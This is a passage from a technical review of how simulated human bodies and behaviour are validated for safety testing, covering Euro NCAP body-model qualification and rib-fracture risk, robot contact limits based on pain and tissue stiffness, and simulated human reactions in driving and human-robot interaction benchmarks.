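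A good score is easier to get where the cadavers varied a lot, because the ellipses are larger. It is also little evidence that the model represents extreme cases well, since the model's curve can be in the middle of the corridor while the people most likely to be hurt are at its edge.

The pass marks differ widely between tests. For a chest under two belts, Euro NCAP requires an ellipse score of at least 0.65 and a DALW score of at least 0.85. For a medium-speed blow to the abdomen, it requires a DALW score of only 0.10 and sets no minimum ellipse score. It based these thresholds on the quality of the cadaver data, on the simulated test rigs and on what existing HBMs could achieve, including THUMS, SAFER HBM and VIVA+. Passing therefore means that a model is roughly as good as its peers, which may not be good enough to support a particular conclusion. Euro NCAP is still investigating why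 several models score low on one series of impacts. It aims to raise the thresholds by 2029.

### From strain to the risk of a broken rib

SAFER HBM converts rib strain to a probability of fracture using an injury risk function from *Rib Cortical Bone Fracture Risk as a Function of Age* (Larsson, Blennow and colleagues, 2021). The function it replaced was based on bone from 12 people, only one of them under 42, and its adjustment for age came from tests of thigh bone.

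The new function is based on tests of strips of rib bone from 58 donors aged 17 to 99. Experimenters had pulled each strip apart at about the rate at which ribs stretch in a 48 km/h frontal crash, and recorded the strain at which it broke. Larsson and colleagues followed a 12-step ISO procedure, which includes checking whether the samples failed in more than one way, looking for data points with undue influence, comparing several types of curve and calculating confidence intervals. Six donors' results looked unusually influential, but the researchers found nothing wrong with the measurements and kept the data.

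They fitted the curve with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to model how long patients live. Here strain takes the place of time, and a piece of bone "survives" until it reaches its breaking strain. The strips gave exact breaking strains, whereas a broken rib in a whole-cadaver test usually shows only that it failed somewhere below the maximum load.

The best-fitting curve was:

risk = Φ[(ln ε + 2.9866 + 0.0130 × age) / 0.3026]

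Here ε is the strain, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. At a strain of 0.02, when the bone has stretched by about 2%, the risk of fracture is about 2% for a 25-year-old, 13% for a 45-year-old and 56% for a 75-year-old. Each decade of age lowers the breaking strain by about 12%. The donor's sex made no significant difference.

The curve is steep enough for small errors in the body model to matter. If the model overestimates the strain by a tenth, giving 0.022 instead of 0.02, the 45-year-old's predicted risk rises from 13% to 21%.

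A person has 24 ribs, and the usual outcome of interest is two or more fractures, or three or more. The method takes the highest strain in each rib, converts it to a risk and combines the 24 risks as if the ribs broke independently. If every rib has a 5% risk, the chance of two or more fractures is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ − 24 × 0.05 × 0.95²³ ≈ 0.34

The assumption that ribs break independently is questionable, because if one of a person's ribs is brittle, the others probably are too. In the extreme case, where all the ribs break together or not at all, the same 5% risk per rib would give only a 5% chance of two or more fractures. The true chance is presumably between 5% and the figure for independent ribs.

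### How well the predictions hold up

The pendulum tests provide only a simple check, since any reasonable model should predict a higher risk of injury from a severe blow than from a mild one. At 4.4 metres per second, the cadavers had an average of 0.4 broken ribs, and SAFER HBM predicted a 2% risk of three or more. At 6.5 metres per second, they averaged more than five, and the model predicted a 94% risk.

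Pipkorn, Niranjan Poojary and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Assessing Injury Prediction with Human Body Models*. They reconstructed eight series of experiments with 90 cadavers and compared SAFER HBM's predicted risk with the fractures in each one. The cadavers in the frontal tests were 19 to 88 years old.

| Impact | Injury | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal (43 cadavers) | 2 or more ribs | 0.90 | 0.14 |
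| Frontal (43 cadavers) | 3 or more ribs | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Oblique and side (47 cadavers) | 2 or more ribs | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Oblique and side (47 cadavers) | 3 or more ribs | 0.87 | 0.18 |

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well the model ranks cases. An AUC of 0.90 means that, given a random cadaver with the injury and a random one without it, the model assigns the injured one the higher risk 90% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The Brier score measures how close the predicted risks are to what happened. It is the average squared difference between each cadaver's predicted risk and its outcome, which is 1 if it had the injury and 0 if it didn't. Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

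Halving every risk the model predicts would not change its AUC, but it would make the model's estimates of how often people are injured much worse.

The ranking is good, though the task was probably easier than it looks if the tests differed much in severity as well as in the cadavers' ages. The probabilities are less impressive. In the oblique and side tests, 22 of the 47 cadavers had two or more broken ribs. Ignoring the model and giving every cadaver a risk of 22/47 would produce a Brier score of 0.249. The model's score was 0.20, a modest improvement. The researchers work at Volvo Cars, Autoliv and Chalmers, where much of the work on SAFER HBM has taken place, so a test by outsiders would be valuable.

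The model does much worse with frail bodies. Larsson and Mishra describe a 35 km/h frontal test that fractured 10 to 13 ribs in each of three men aged 68 to 93. SAFER HBM predicted a 19% risk of two or more fractured ribs. The risk function accounts for older bone breaking at a lower strain, but the simulated ribcage has the material and structure of a younger man's, so the model probably underestimates the strain.

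Compared with data from living people, the simulations made the opposite error and overestimated injury risk. Larsson and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated frontal crashes with 5,083 real ones from a US database, in which 185 occupants had two or more broken ribs. For a 30-year-old, the simulations reached a 50% risk when the crash changed the car's speed by 69 km/h, while the real-world estimate was 98 km/h. For a 70-year-old, the simulations reached that risk at a speed change 17 km/h below the real-world estimate. The old risk function was even further off for the 30-year-old, but slightly closer for the 70-year-old. Some of this gap may come from the generic car interior, the independence assumption, errors in estimating crash speeds, or doctors missing fractures that an autopsy would find.

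These errors may largely cancel in a comparison of two seat belts, but not in an estimate of how many drivers will break ribs. Larsson and Mishra make a similar distinction about a restraint system that cut the predicted risk to 1% in a 30 km/h crash. They would expect cadaver tests to give similar results, but they don't believe everyone would have such a low risk.

### Euro NCAP's procedure

Euro NCAP began collecting human body model simulations from carmakers in 2026. The current rules are the July 2026 versions of CP 550, which covers the body model, and CP 551, which covers the crash simulations.

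A new human body model (HBM) needs full qualification. Its developer uses it to simulate the cadaver experiments in CP 550, which come from 19 published series dating from 1971 to 2019, although a few don't yet count towards the result. Euro NCAP issues a certificate if the model reaches every minimum score and meets the requirements for body size and outputs.

A carmaker using a certified model then has to complete a shorter comparability demonstration, because software settings can change how a model behaves. It reruns a test of a belt across the chest and a frontal sled test. Each score has to be within 0.1 of the model's score in the full qualification. Scores this close show that the carmaker is using essentially the same model, with the same faults. If any score differs by more, the model needs full qualification again.

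Under CP 551, the carmaker puts the HBM in the driver's seat for a 50 km/h frontal crash and simulates four seat positions. The first is the one used for Hybrid III. The second comes from a formula that predicts where a man of that build would put the seat, and the other two are further forward and further back to allow for the formula's error. Automatic checks reject simulations with obvious numerical problems. For example, the body must move less than 10 millimetres up or down in the first 5 milliseconds, because a larger movement would suggest that it started out wedged into the seat or floating above it.

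Euro NCAP currently uses the results from human body models (HBMs) only for monitoring. They don't affect a car's rating, but a carmaker must submit them to be eligible for full points in the virtual tests that use dummies. Euro NCAP considers HBMs good at predicting how a body moves but doesn't yet accept them as standard instruments for predicting chest injury. It is collecting data on the strain in every rib and plans to score rib-fracture risk from 2029.

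A certificate could easily give a carmaker too much confidence in a model. Euro NCAP warns carmakers in its *Certificate of Qualification* (2026) for HBM-Connect, a model from Humanetics, that passing "does not replace the need for comprehensive model validation" and urges them to ask for evidence of that validation. It included the same note in the certificate for a model from the Global Human Body Models Consortium (GHBMC). In V&V 40's terms, each certificate covers a narrow context of use, and anyone using the model to answer a different question needs further evidence.

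### How well simulated dummies match real ones

The virtual tests that already count towards the rating use software versions of the Hybrid III dummy, which engineers can check against the physical one. Klug, Ressi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, using two cars and three sizes of dummy at 35, 50 and 56 km/h. They rated the similarity of simulated and measured signals on an ISO scale from 0 to 1.

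Simulated accelerations matched the physical tests fairly well, with scores above 0.6 almost everywhere and above 0.5 in the rest. The legs matched less well, and the score for knee movement reached 0.5 in only two configurations. In the first car, the simulations greatly overestimated the load on the lower shin. In the second, only one leg measurement exceeded half the permitted limit in the physical tests, and the simulation greatly underestimated it. Leg results were similarly poor in three Chinese pilot studies. Klug and colleagues suspect a mixture of variable physical tests and imperfect models of the dummy and footwell, but they couldn't separate the causes. Euro NCAP has left the legs out of the virtual assessment for now.

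Some errors came from how the dummy sat. In the first car, the engineers couldn't put the belt on the real small-female dummy where it was in the simulation, because of how the belt lay against the dummy's breasts.

These comparisons show only that software can reproduce a dummy, which may itself respond unlike a person. But if Euro NCAP doubts a simulated result, a laboratory can repeat the test physically. Because nobody can do that with an HBM, Klug and colleagues emphasize qualification and being able to trace whether anyone has altered a model between simulations.

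### Whose body is it?

CP 550 currently covers only an average man, 175.3 centimetres tall and weighing 77.3 kilograms, with a tolerance of 5%. However, according to *Cross-sectional properties of rib geometry from an adult population*, developers commonly take an HBM's anatomy from one person of the right height and build, whose individual bones may not be typical.

The VIVA+ developers reversed the usual order by modelling the average woman first, at 162 centimetres and 62 kilograms, and reshaping her to make the man. A landmark study had recommended an average female dummy in 1983, but the standard sizes became an average man, a small woman and a large man. That neglect still affects the data. The developers could check how the man's weight is distributed around the body against cadaver measurements, but they found nothing comparable for an average woman, so they borrowed estimates that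 assumed the same density throughout the body.

Reshaping an HBM is cheap compared with building a dummy. Fortune (2025) puts the price of a fully equipped advanced female dummy at around $1 million. Larsson and Mishra describe a study that simulated the same crash with 400 differently sized versions of SAFER HBM. Rib-fracture risk and how far the pelvis moved forward both varied widely. They argue that rating schemes shouldn't limit HBMs to the old dummy sizes. But the results from a reshaped model are still predictions, and nobody may have tested bodies of that shape. Larsson and Mishra also call for cadaver tests that vary sex, age and size while keeping the test conditions fixed.

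Injury limits scaled down from adults can be badly wrong for children. Euro NCAP's upper limit for chest compression in its dummy of a six-year-old comes from scaled-down adult values. In adults, chest compression is closely related to broken ribs, but young children rarely break ribs because their chests are flexible. Ellway and colleagues therefore advise caution with these limits.

The difference in risk between women and men depends on the outcome and the age of the car. NHTSA reports that women's risk of dying is 18% higher than men's overall, but only 6.3% higher in vehicles from 2010–2020 and 2.9% higher in those from 2015–2020. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, found that women in their 20s to 40s were about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age in matched crashes. However, their data go back to 1975 and include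 many cars without modern belts and airbags.

The gap in injuries is larger. Guessing Headlights' *Study Finds Women Face Significantly Higher Injury Risk In Car Crashes* reports that Graz University of Technology found women in Austrian crashes from 2012 to 2024 had a 60% higher risk of injury than men. Part of such a gap can come from the cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that men more often drive pickups and heavier vehicles, and are more often driving the striking car. In comparable frontal crashes, it still found women more than two and a half times as likely as men to have moderate leg injuries.

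Making a male model smaller probably won't reproduce these differences. In a 2026 NHTSA study, according to Automotive Fleet, height had no significant association with risk for 86% of the injuries examined, but a body mass index of 30 or more was often associated with higher risk. The rib-bone tests found no significant effect of sex on breaking strain, so any difference between women's and men's rib fractures more likely comes from chest shape, belt position or the crash itself. Age has a clearer effect on the bone, and Ellway and colleagues estimate that older occupants are about twice as likely to be injured as younger ones.

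For 2029, Euro NCAP plans to add a human body model (HBM) of an average woman, a size for which no frontal-impact dummy exists. It is also considering the THOR-05F dummy and EvaRID, which represents an average woman in rear impacts.

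## Contact: how skin, tissue and joints give way

A robot arm moving at walking pace is unlikely to break anyone's ribs, so injury risk functions from car safety don't help much in judging it. Pain, bruises and pinched skin are more likely. These depend heavily on compliance, or how easily the body part gives way, because the same arm at the same speed pushes much harder against a forehead than against a belly.

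### How stiffness limits speed

Suppose a robot arm bumps into someone's chest. To a first approximation the chest acts as a spring with stiffness k, which is the force it takes to compress it by one unit of distance. The arm keeps pushing in until the spring has absorbed the energy of the collision, ½μv². Here v is the speed at which arm and chest approach each other, and μ is their reduced mass, which allows for the chest moving away. If the moving part of the robot has mass m₁ and the body part has mass m₂, then μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). A spring that pushes back with force F has absorbed F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within F:

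v = F/√(μk)

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and allows a force of 280 newtons in a brief impact. It lists no masses, but if we assume that 10 kg of robot is moving and that the chest has 40 kg of body behind it, the reduced mass μ is 8 kg. The permitted speed is then 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second.

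If the chest were really four times as stiff, the permitted speed would halve to 0.31 metres per second, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of stiffness. A tester who didn't know this and ran the robot at 0.63 metres per second would expose the person to about 560 newtons, twice the limit.

The formula only covers contact driven by the robot's momentum. A robot that drives a spoon to a fixed depth keeps pushing until the spoon reaches that depth. The force is then roughly stiffness times depth, so a fourfold error in stiffness causes a fourfold error in force.

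Real tissue also differs from a simple spring in that it stiffens as it compresses and resists a fast push more than a slow one. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) used the spring model to plan their experiments on volunteers, but they call it a considerable simplification in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

Pressure matters as well as force. If 140 newtons are spread evenly over four square centimetres of breastbone, the pressure is 35 newtons per square centimetre. If the same force acts on one square centimetre, the pressure is 140, which is above the 120 that DGUV allows there for a lasting push. A robot fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. Excess pressure is usually reduced with padding or a rounder tool.

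### Clamping and free impact

When a robot bumps someone in open space, the person can move away, and the force rises and falls within a fraction of a second. But if its gripper traps someone's hand against a table, the force lasts until the robot backs off. DGUV therefore allows only 140 newtons on a clamped chest, half the limit for an impact, and the same factor of two applies everywhere below the head. A clamping force may briefly exceed its own limit if it stays within the limit for impacts.

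In the chest example, a person with their back to a wall can't move away, so μ rises to the robot's full 10 kg and the permitted speed falls to 0.56 metres per second. The robot's controls must also keep the lasting force below 140 newtons, a limit this formula doesn't cover.

For the head, DGUV gives no higher limit for impacts and tells designers to rule out contact as far as they can. That is reasonable advice for a factory, but designers of feeding robots can't follow it.

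### Limits based on pain

The first German definition of a tolerable collision, as reported in KANBrief (2010), ruled out deep, bleeding wounds, fractures and other damage to muscles and bones. The pressure limits that followed were based on pain rather than injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small angular plunger against 100 people and recorded when the pressure became painful. The results went into ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, published in 2016.

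The limit at each body location is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below the limit. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of ISO/TS 15066 that unintended contact should not go beyond the onset of pain. The limits are still some way below the loads that cause injury, though. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the load at which pain began.

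The force limits had a weaker basis. Researchers took them from 180 publications by looking for loads that cause less than the mildest grade of injury on the standard scale. DGUV considers the limits conservative enough, but nobody had tested them on volunteers when ISO adopted them.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues set out to replace them by testing 112 people at 28 body locations. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pressed a block into the skin at one millimetre per second. The volunteer held a switch and pressed it fully when the pressure became slightly painful, which made the block spring back. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said it hurt. The true threshold lay between the last two blows, so the researchers used the midpoint. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before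 the blow.

With a blunt, foam-covered contact, the limits for impact were 1.1 to 2.7 times those for clamping, depending on the location on the body. Doubling the clamping limit everywhere is therefore too generous for some parts of the body and too strict for others. Pain thresholds also differ between studies. The researchers tested a control group of 11 the same way an earlier study had tested 90 men, and the limits differed by up to 82% at individual locations.

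In 2025 the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 moved into the main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), puts the contact limits in an "informative" annex, which makes them guidance rather than requirements. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German insurers' institute for occupational safety (IFA), the new version was meant to include verified limits. The standard also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be safe for close work with people. For example, an arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver.

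### Who was left out

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues accepted only people of working age (16 to 67 in Germany) and excluded anyone with a medical condition that could have caused complications or biased the results. Their doctors ruled out tests on the side of the neck because a blow there might damage important nerves, so the researchers estimated the neck limit by multiplying the temple limit by 1.2, the ratio between the two sites in the Mainz data. They also didn't test the chest muscle in women, out of respect for personal boundaries, so the proposed limit there comes from tests on men.

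Women's and men's thresholds differed in some parts of the body. The proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male, but a tester can enter a different share in the statistical model.

These gaps matter less in a factory than in a care home. An 80-year-old with fragile skin may bruise before she feels pain, and someone who has lost feeling in an arm after a stroke may not feel it at all. The pain threshold of a healthy 40-year-old is weak evidence about either of them. ISO (2025) accordingly excludes healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, consumer products and the lifting of people from the scope of ISO 10218-2. A company that tests a care robot against the factory limits is applying them outside their intended context.

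### A spring in place of a chest

To check each new robot, testers have it hit a measuring device instead of a volunteer. The device has a spring and a pad that deform roughly as the body part would, a sensor that records the force, and usually a thin film that records the pressure. It is a very crude simulated person, but it only has to reproduce how the body part deforms. In DGUV's table, the spring has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen, 75 for the hand and 150 for the forehead.

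ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to take and analyse such measurements and what characteristics the devices must have. According to Fraunhofer IFF's *New ISO Standard for Testing the Forces of Cobot Collisions*, earlier national rules left many points open and partly contradicted each other. ISO/PAS 5672 doesn't cover rubbing, shearing or falls. It also excludes consumer and medical robots, though testers may use its methods for them where suitable. Rubbing and shearing seem likely to matter a good deal for a robot that washes or dresses people.

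The tester bolts the device to something rigid, even when the test represents a free impact, because this makes the results repeatable. But a bolted device can't move away as a person would. With the masses assumed above, this overstates the force on the chest by about 12%. For a hand and forearm with an effective mass of 1 kg, it would overstate the force more than threefold. IFA says testers can adjust the readings for the body part and posture, using corrections from studies of volunteers. Uncorrected readings are too high, which is the safer error when checking a limit.

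### Checking the springs against volunteers

Behrens and Zimmermann (2022), in *Bestimmung biomechanischer Korridore zur Bewertung von mechanischen Gefährdungen*, point out that the spring values in ISO/TS 15066 came from the same literature survey as the force limits, and that nobody had checked either set experimentally. They warn that combining the new limits with the old spring values would certainly give wrong results and could seriously endanger workers.

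To find better values, they went back to the pendulum tests and plotted force against how far the tissue compressed at 24 body locations. The method resembles Euro NCAP's use of corridors to judge body models. Most of the curves start shallow and then rise in a nearly straight line, and the slope of that line was used as the stiffness a device should have.

The researchers could use only the tests with a small aluminium block, because the foam on the blunt contact had compressed along with the skin. The block reached the pain threshold at lower forces, so they scaled the curves up to match the limits for blunt contact, from 118 to 170 newtons for the forearm muscle. They justified this with an earlier experiment in which pain began at about the same depth of compression for blocks of different sizes, although the forces differed. If this holds generally, whether a touch hurts depends on how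 far the tissue gives way, which force measures only indirectly.

A separate spring for every location would be impractical, so Behrens and Zimmermann grouped the locations and allowed a body part to be at most 25% stiffer than the spring that represents it. Under the speed formula, a 25% error in stiffness changes the permitted speed by about 12%.

IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) adjusts force limits for testers whose springs still don't match the tissue's stiffness. It gives the force at which the tester's spring would absorb as much energy as the tissue can before reaching its limit. Only energy absorbed after the robot has detected the contact counts. In IFA's example, the limit for the arm is 150 newtons on a device with a 25-newton-per-millimetre spring. DGUV's older table allows 300 newtons on an upper arm, with a slightly stiffer spring. The limit for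 the hand changes much less, from 280 to 250 newtons. A robot that only just passed for contact with an upper arm in 2017 could therefore fail badly now.

DGUV reports that swapping springs in tests of real robots changed the measured forces only slightly, whereas the formula predicts that going from a spring of 75 to one of 25 would cut the force by about 40%. The likely explanation is that a modern arm senses contact and brakes, so its controls affect the force as much as its momentum does. DGUV lets testers use just the 75-newton spring if the robot can't reach the head or neck. IFA, whose conversion ignores the robot's controls, recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft one. IFA's advice seems safer, since it doesn't rely on knowing how the robot will react.

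### A soft head for a feeding robot

In 2017 DGUV hoped simulations might one day replace these measurements but said no suitable tools existed yet. Care robot researchers already rely on simulated contact, often without measured forces to compare it with.

For example, San and colleagues built a motionless head model for a feeding robot and gave all its soft tissue the same stiffness, an elastic modulus of 50 kilopascals. They chose this value partly from published ones, which range from 18 to 24 kilopascals for fat and from 39 to 164 for muscle, and partly by testing what made the model work. They have not yet checked the model against real mouths.

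The lowest peak force, 2.08 newtons, came from a shallow, tilted entry. San and colleagues preferred a straight entry with a peak of 2.89 newtons because the forces summed over the whole movement were lower, and they doubted that anyone would notice the difference. But both peaks are averages over all the points where the spoon touches the mouth at that moment. The total force is larger whenever the spoon touches at more than one point, and the force at a single point on the gum may also be larger than the average.

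The robot drives the spoon to a set depth, so the force should rise roughly in proportion to stiffness. The 2.89-newton force would fall to about 1 newton with the softest published value for fat and rise to about 9.5 newtons with the stiffest value for muscle. None of these forces can be compared directly with the insurers' limits, because the only facial site in their table is the jaw muscle, which researchers pressed from the outside.

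The advice to go "straight in, straight out" is more reliable than the force values, because a wrong stiffness would raise or lower the force on every path and might well leave the paths in the same order. The advice is good enough for choosing a first path to try with supervised volunteers who hold their heads still, though a tongue or moving lips could change which path is best.

A rigid model of the mouth can be good enough for a narrower purpose. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* treated the mouth as a hard elliptical tube and the food as rigid when planning how to bring a bite in. Real lips and food give way, so the planner rules out some paths that would work. That error mostly limits the robot's options, whereas overestimating how far a mouth gives way could lead the robot to push food against someone's teeth.

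### A strap fitted to data

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, took their contact values from measurements. They studied a robot that walks behind a person and steadies them through a strap around the pelvis. They modeled the strap and the flesh under it as springs and dampers in six directions, three for sliding and three for turning, which makes 12 values. Earlier simulations had set such values by trial and error or by eye.

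Five healthy people moved about in the harness while cameras tracked them. A search algorithm then adjusted the 12 values until the simulated strap moved like the real one, and the researchers repeated this ten times per person. For seven of the values, the differences between people were small compared with the differences between repeats. Yang and colleagues propose using the same seven for everyone and refining only the other five for each new person.

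To test the model on a sixth person, they skipped the refinement and used the group's averages for all 12. The results were still fairly good. The strap's sideways movement relative to the pelvis had a spread of 8.4 millimetres, compared with 9.8 in reality, while a very soft setting gave 22 and a very stiff one gave 1. Up-and-down movement, however, was only about half what it should have been.

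The seven shared values may be less certain than they seem. A value counts as shareable if people differ little compared with the noise in the fits, so very noisy fits can also make a value qualify. The strap's vertical stiffness is one of the seven, but its 95% range runs from 377 to 39,400 newtons per metre, so the data may not determine it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with another value, which ended up at the edge of the range they had allowed.

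They also checked whether the strap changed the simulated person's walk in the right way. The simulated hip moved through a range of 28.3 degrees, close to the real 27.0, but the very soft setting gave 28.5, so hip range hardly distinguishes a good strap model from a bad one. At the ankle, attaching the robot increased the real person's range but reduced the simulated person's.

Like the soft head, the strap model isn't backed by force measurements. It can support conclusions about how far the strap lets a healthy adult's hips move, but not about whether the strap would bruise a frail adult.

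### Shoulders and arms

Joints also give way, but only within a limited range. *Haptic Shoulder for Rendering Biomechanically Accurate Joint Limits for Human-Robot Physical Interactions* (Peiros, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a physical shoulder called SHULDRD, with an arm that a robot can grab and move. Its motors resist increasingly as the arm nears the end of its range, as stretched tendons would.

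How far a person can raise an arm sideways depends on how the upper arm is rotated, and SHULDRD reproduces this. The device began to resist at 90 degrees when the arm was turned 50 degrees inward, and at 165 degrees when it was turned 80 degrees outward. It covers all but 4% of the directions that a human shoulder can reach, although two of its axes line up when the arm is straight out to the side, which rules out some movements. Its default limits are averages for people aged 25 to 39. A tester can enter different limits, and would need to do so to simulate a patient with a stiff shoulder.

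The forces are much less realistic. Peiros and colleagues took the shape of the resistance curve from laboratory tests that pulled on human tendons, then scaled it down to suit small motors and keep the device safe to use. They report that SHULDRD closely follows this scaled-down curve. Tests on SHULDRD can therefore show whether a robot notices growing resistance and backs off in time, but not how hard it can safely pull on a real shoulder.

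Moving an injured person also requires a secure grip. Zhao, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *A High-Fidelity Simulation Framework for Grasping Stability Analysis in Human Casualty Manipulation*, simulated a robot hand gripping a man's upper arm and pulling two centimetres towards the wrist. They modelled the arm once as a rigid body, as most robotics software would, and once as a deformable finite-element model of the kind crash researchers use. At a grip force of 40 newtons, the rigid arm resisted the pull with less than 10 newtons and the soft arm with almost 50, because the flesh bulged around the fingers and held them in place.

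The rigid simulation predicts that the arm will slip, so a robot that relied on it might squeeze a wounded person much harder than necessary. But if the real hold is weaker than the soft simulation predicts, a robot that relied on that one could lose its grip. Zhao and colleagues treat the soft result as the realistic one, but they compared it only with the rigid simulation, and some of them work for the company that developed the body model. Part of the difference between the two results may also come from the rigid simulation's friction setting, which caps sideways force at a fixed fraction of the grip force.

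The soft simulation takes over 10 hours per grasp, so a robot can't use it to plan in real time. Testing the grip on real arms might be quicker. Its force of 40 newtons is well below the 150 that DGUV allows on a clamped upper arm, so researchers could probably test it on healthy volunteers, provided the robot's fingers had no sharp edges.

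## Reactions: how people move, brace and avoid

A person who sees a robot arm coming may lean away, freeze or push back, whereas a measuring spring stays where the tester bolts it. Testers can represent these reactions in five ways: a body that never moves, recorded movement, fixed rules, a model that has learned from data or experience, or a live person in virtual reality. The later options generally cost more and are harder to repeat exactly, but they can reveal harms that a motionless body cannot.

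### Still bodies and recorded movement

A motionless simulated body is enough to test whether a feeding robot can reach the mouth and how hard it presses on someone who keeps still. It can't reveal harms that start with the person's own movement, such as when a hand reaches for the spoon and gets caught under the robot's arm.

Recorded movement adds realistic timing. *HandoverSim* (Chao, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) uses motion capture of ten people who picked up objects from a table and held them out to an imaginary partner. In the simulation, a robot has to take the object without touching the hand. A planner that took no account of the hand touched it in 28% of trials, compared with 17% for a system that tended to approach from the front. The simulated hand follows its recorded path whatever the robot does and then waits in the air, so the test can't show whether a real person would pull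 their fingers away in time. Chao and colleagues call it rather naive to assume that people won't react to the robot, but they argue that the assumption fits people who hand things over while concentrating on something else.

Playback becomes unrealistic when the agent under test acts differently from the one in the recording. Suppose a pedestrian stepped into the road because she saw a driver slow down. If the car under test keeps its speed, the recorded pedestrian steps out anyway, and the test counts a collision that a real person would probably have avoided by waiting. Playback can just as easily hide a fault. If the recorded driver didn't slow down and the pedestrian waited, she will still wait when the car under test stops for her, so the tester never finds out whether that car would set off again just as she began to cross.

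Simulation error depends on how people respond to everything that has happened so far, but playback shows what somebody did after a different history. The match can be excellent while the agent copies the recorded driver, then become useless soon after the agent stops copying. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving benchmark, notes that the simulation "quickly diverges" once the planner (the software that chooses the car's path) departs from the recording. Scoring can add to the problem because some rules compare the car with the recorded human driver and so penalize a planner that drives well but differently, according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026).

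Playback is still a reasonable way to test, because every agent faces exactly the same people and the result doesn't depend on a model of how those people react. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its driving software among reactive traffic but tests it on recordings for this reason. But a good score on recordings may not carry over to traffic that reacts. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained to imitate human drivers score 85 to 90 out of 100 in played-back traffic but have difficulty adapting when the other cars react.

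*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses human movements generated by a model instead of recordings, and fixes them in advance so that every robot faces the same disturbances. All three robot controllers succeeded in only 10% of the "intruder" tasks, in which a simulated person interferes with the robot's work. They often carried on with their original plan and came unsafely close to the person. This is good evidence that such a failure can occur, but it can't reliably show how often anyone would get hurt, because the intruder doesn't step back when the arm approaches, and the simulation estimates contact from hand positions and distances instead of simulating the physics.

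Liu and colleagues warn that HRIBench "should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation". Even the perfect safety score that one controller got in the cooperative tasks means only that it was safe around people who moved as planned. HRIBench may be more useful for training. Adding its simulated data raised one controller's success on a real robot arm from 3 of 30 trials to 13.

### Fixed rules

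In driving tests, the other cars often follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front. An IDM car slows down if the car under test pulls in ahead of it, so a tester can check whether the planner leaves enough room. But IDM cars keep to the middle of their lanes and never swerve. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an IDM car that forces its way through a junction as if the car under test weren't there.

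nuPlan doesn't apply even this rule to pedestrians and cyclists, because its developers found their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The people a car is most likely to injure badly are therefore the ones who can't react to it.

Pedestrians in CARLA, another driving simulator, do react. They walk to a destination and make simple moves to avoid whatever is nearby, but they don't judge whether it is safe to cross. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) compared them with COMMOTIONS, a model of how pedestrians see, decide and move, with settings that vary between individuals. A car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. The COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed ahead of the car about 10% of the time at 6 seconds and nearly always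 at 18. Real pedestrians also cross more readily when they have more time. CARLA's pedestrians showed no clear pattern and had several collisions, while the COMMOTIONS pedestrians had none.

The collisions may not have been false alarms. Each car controller had only 80 runs with COMMOTIONS pedestrians, and by the 3/n rule, 80 runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of nearly 4%. Even that limit is too low, because the 80 runs involved at most 20 different individuals. A pedestrian who walks out regardless of traffic may also realistically represent someone looking at a phone, and replacing that pedestrian removes such people from the test.

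Tuning a car on exaggerated pedestrians can make it brake sharply more often than it needs to. Wang and colleagues adjusted the distance at which a car starts an emergency stop, using either the eight riskiest COMMOTIONS pedestrians or a set of jaywalkers who dash out, freeze or run back. Neither version of the car had an unsafe encounter, defined as the car and the pedestrian passing the same point less than 1.5 seconds apart. But the car tuned on jaywalkers braked sharply in 38% of encounters and lost 0.25 seconds per encounter, compared with 17% and 0.05 seconds for the car tuned on COMMOTIONS pedestrians.

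But this comparison favors the COMMOTIONS tuning, because every test pedestrian came from COMMOTIONS, including the eight used for tuning. The more cautious car might well do better with people who actually dash into the road.

### How quickly people react

Some rules also give everyone the same reaction time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, uses simple driver models to define which collisions an automated car should avoid. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes two of them. One driver starts braking 0.35 seconds after the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on speed, and the other does so 0.6 seconds after it falls below two seconds. If two cars are closing at 20 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 5 metres in the 0.25 seconds by which those delays differ.

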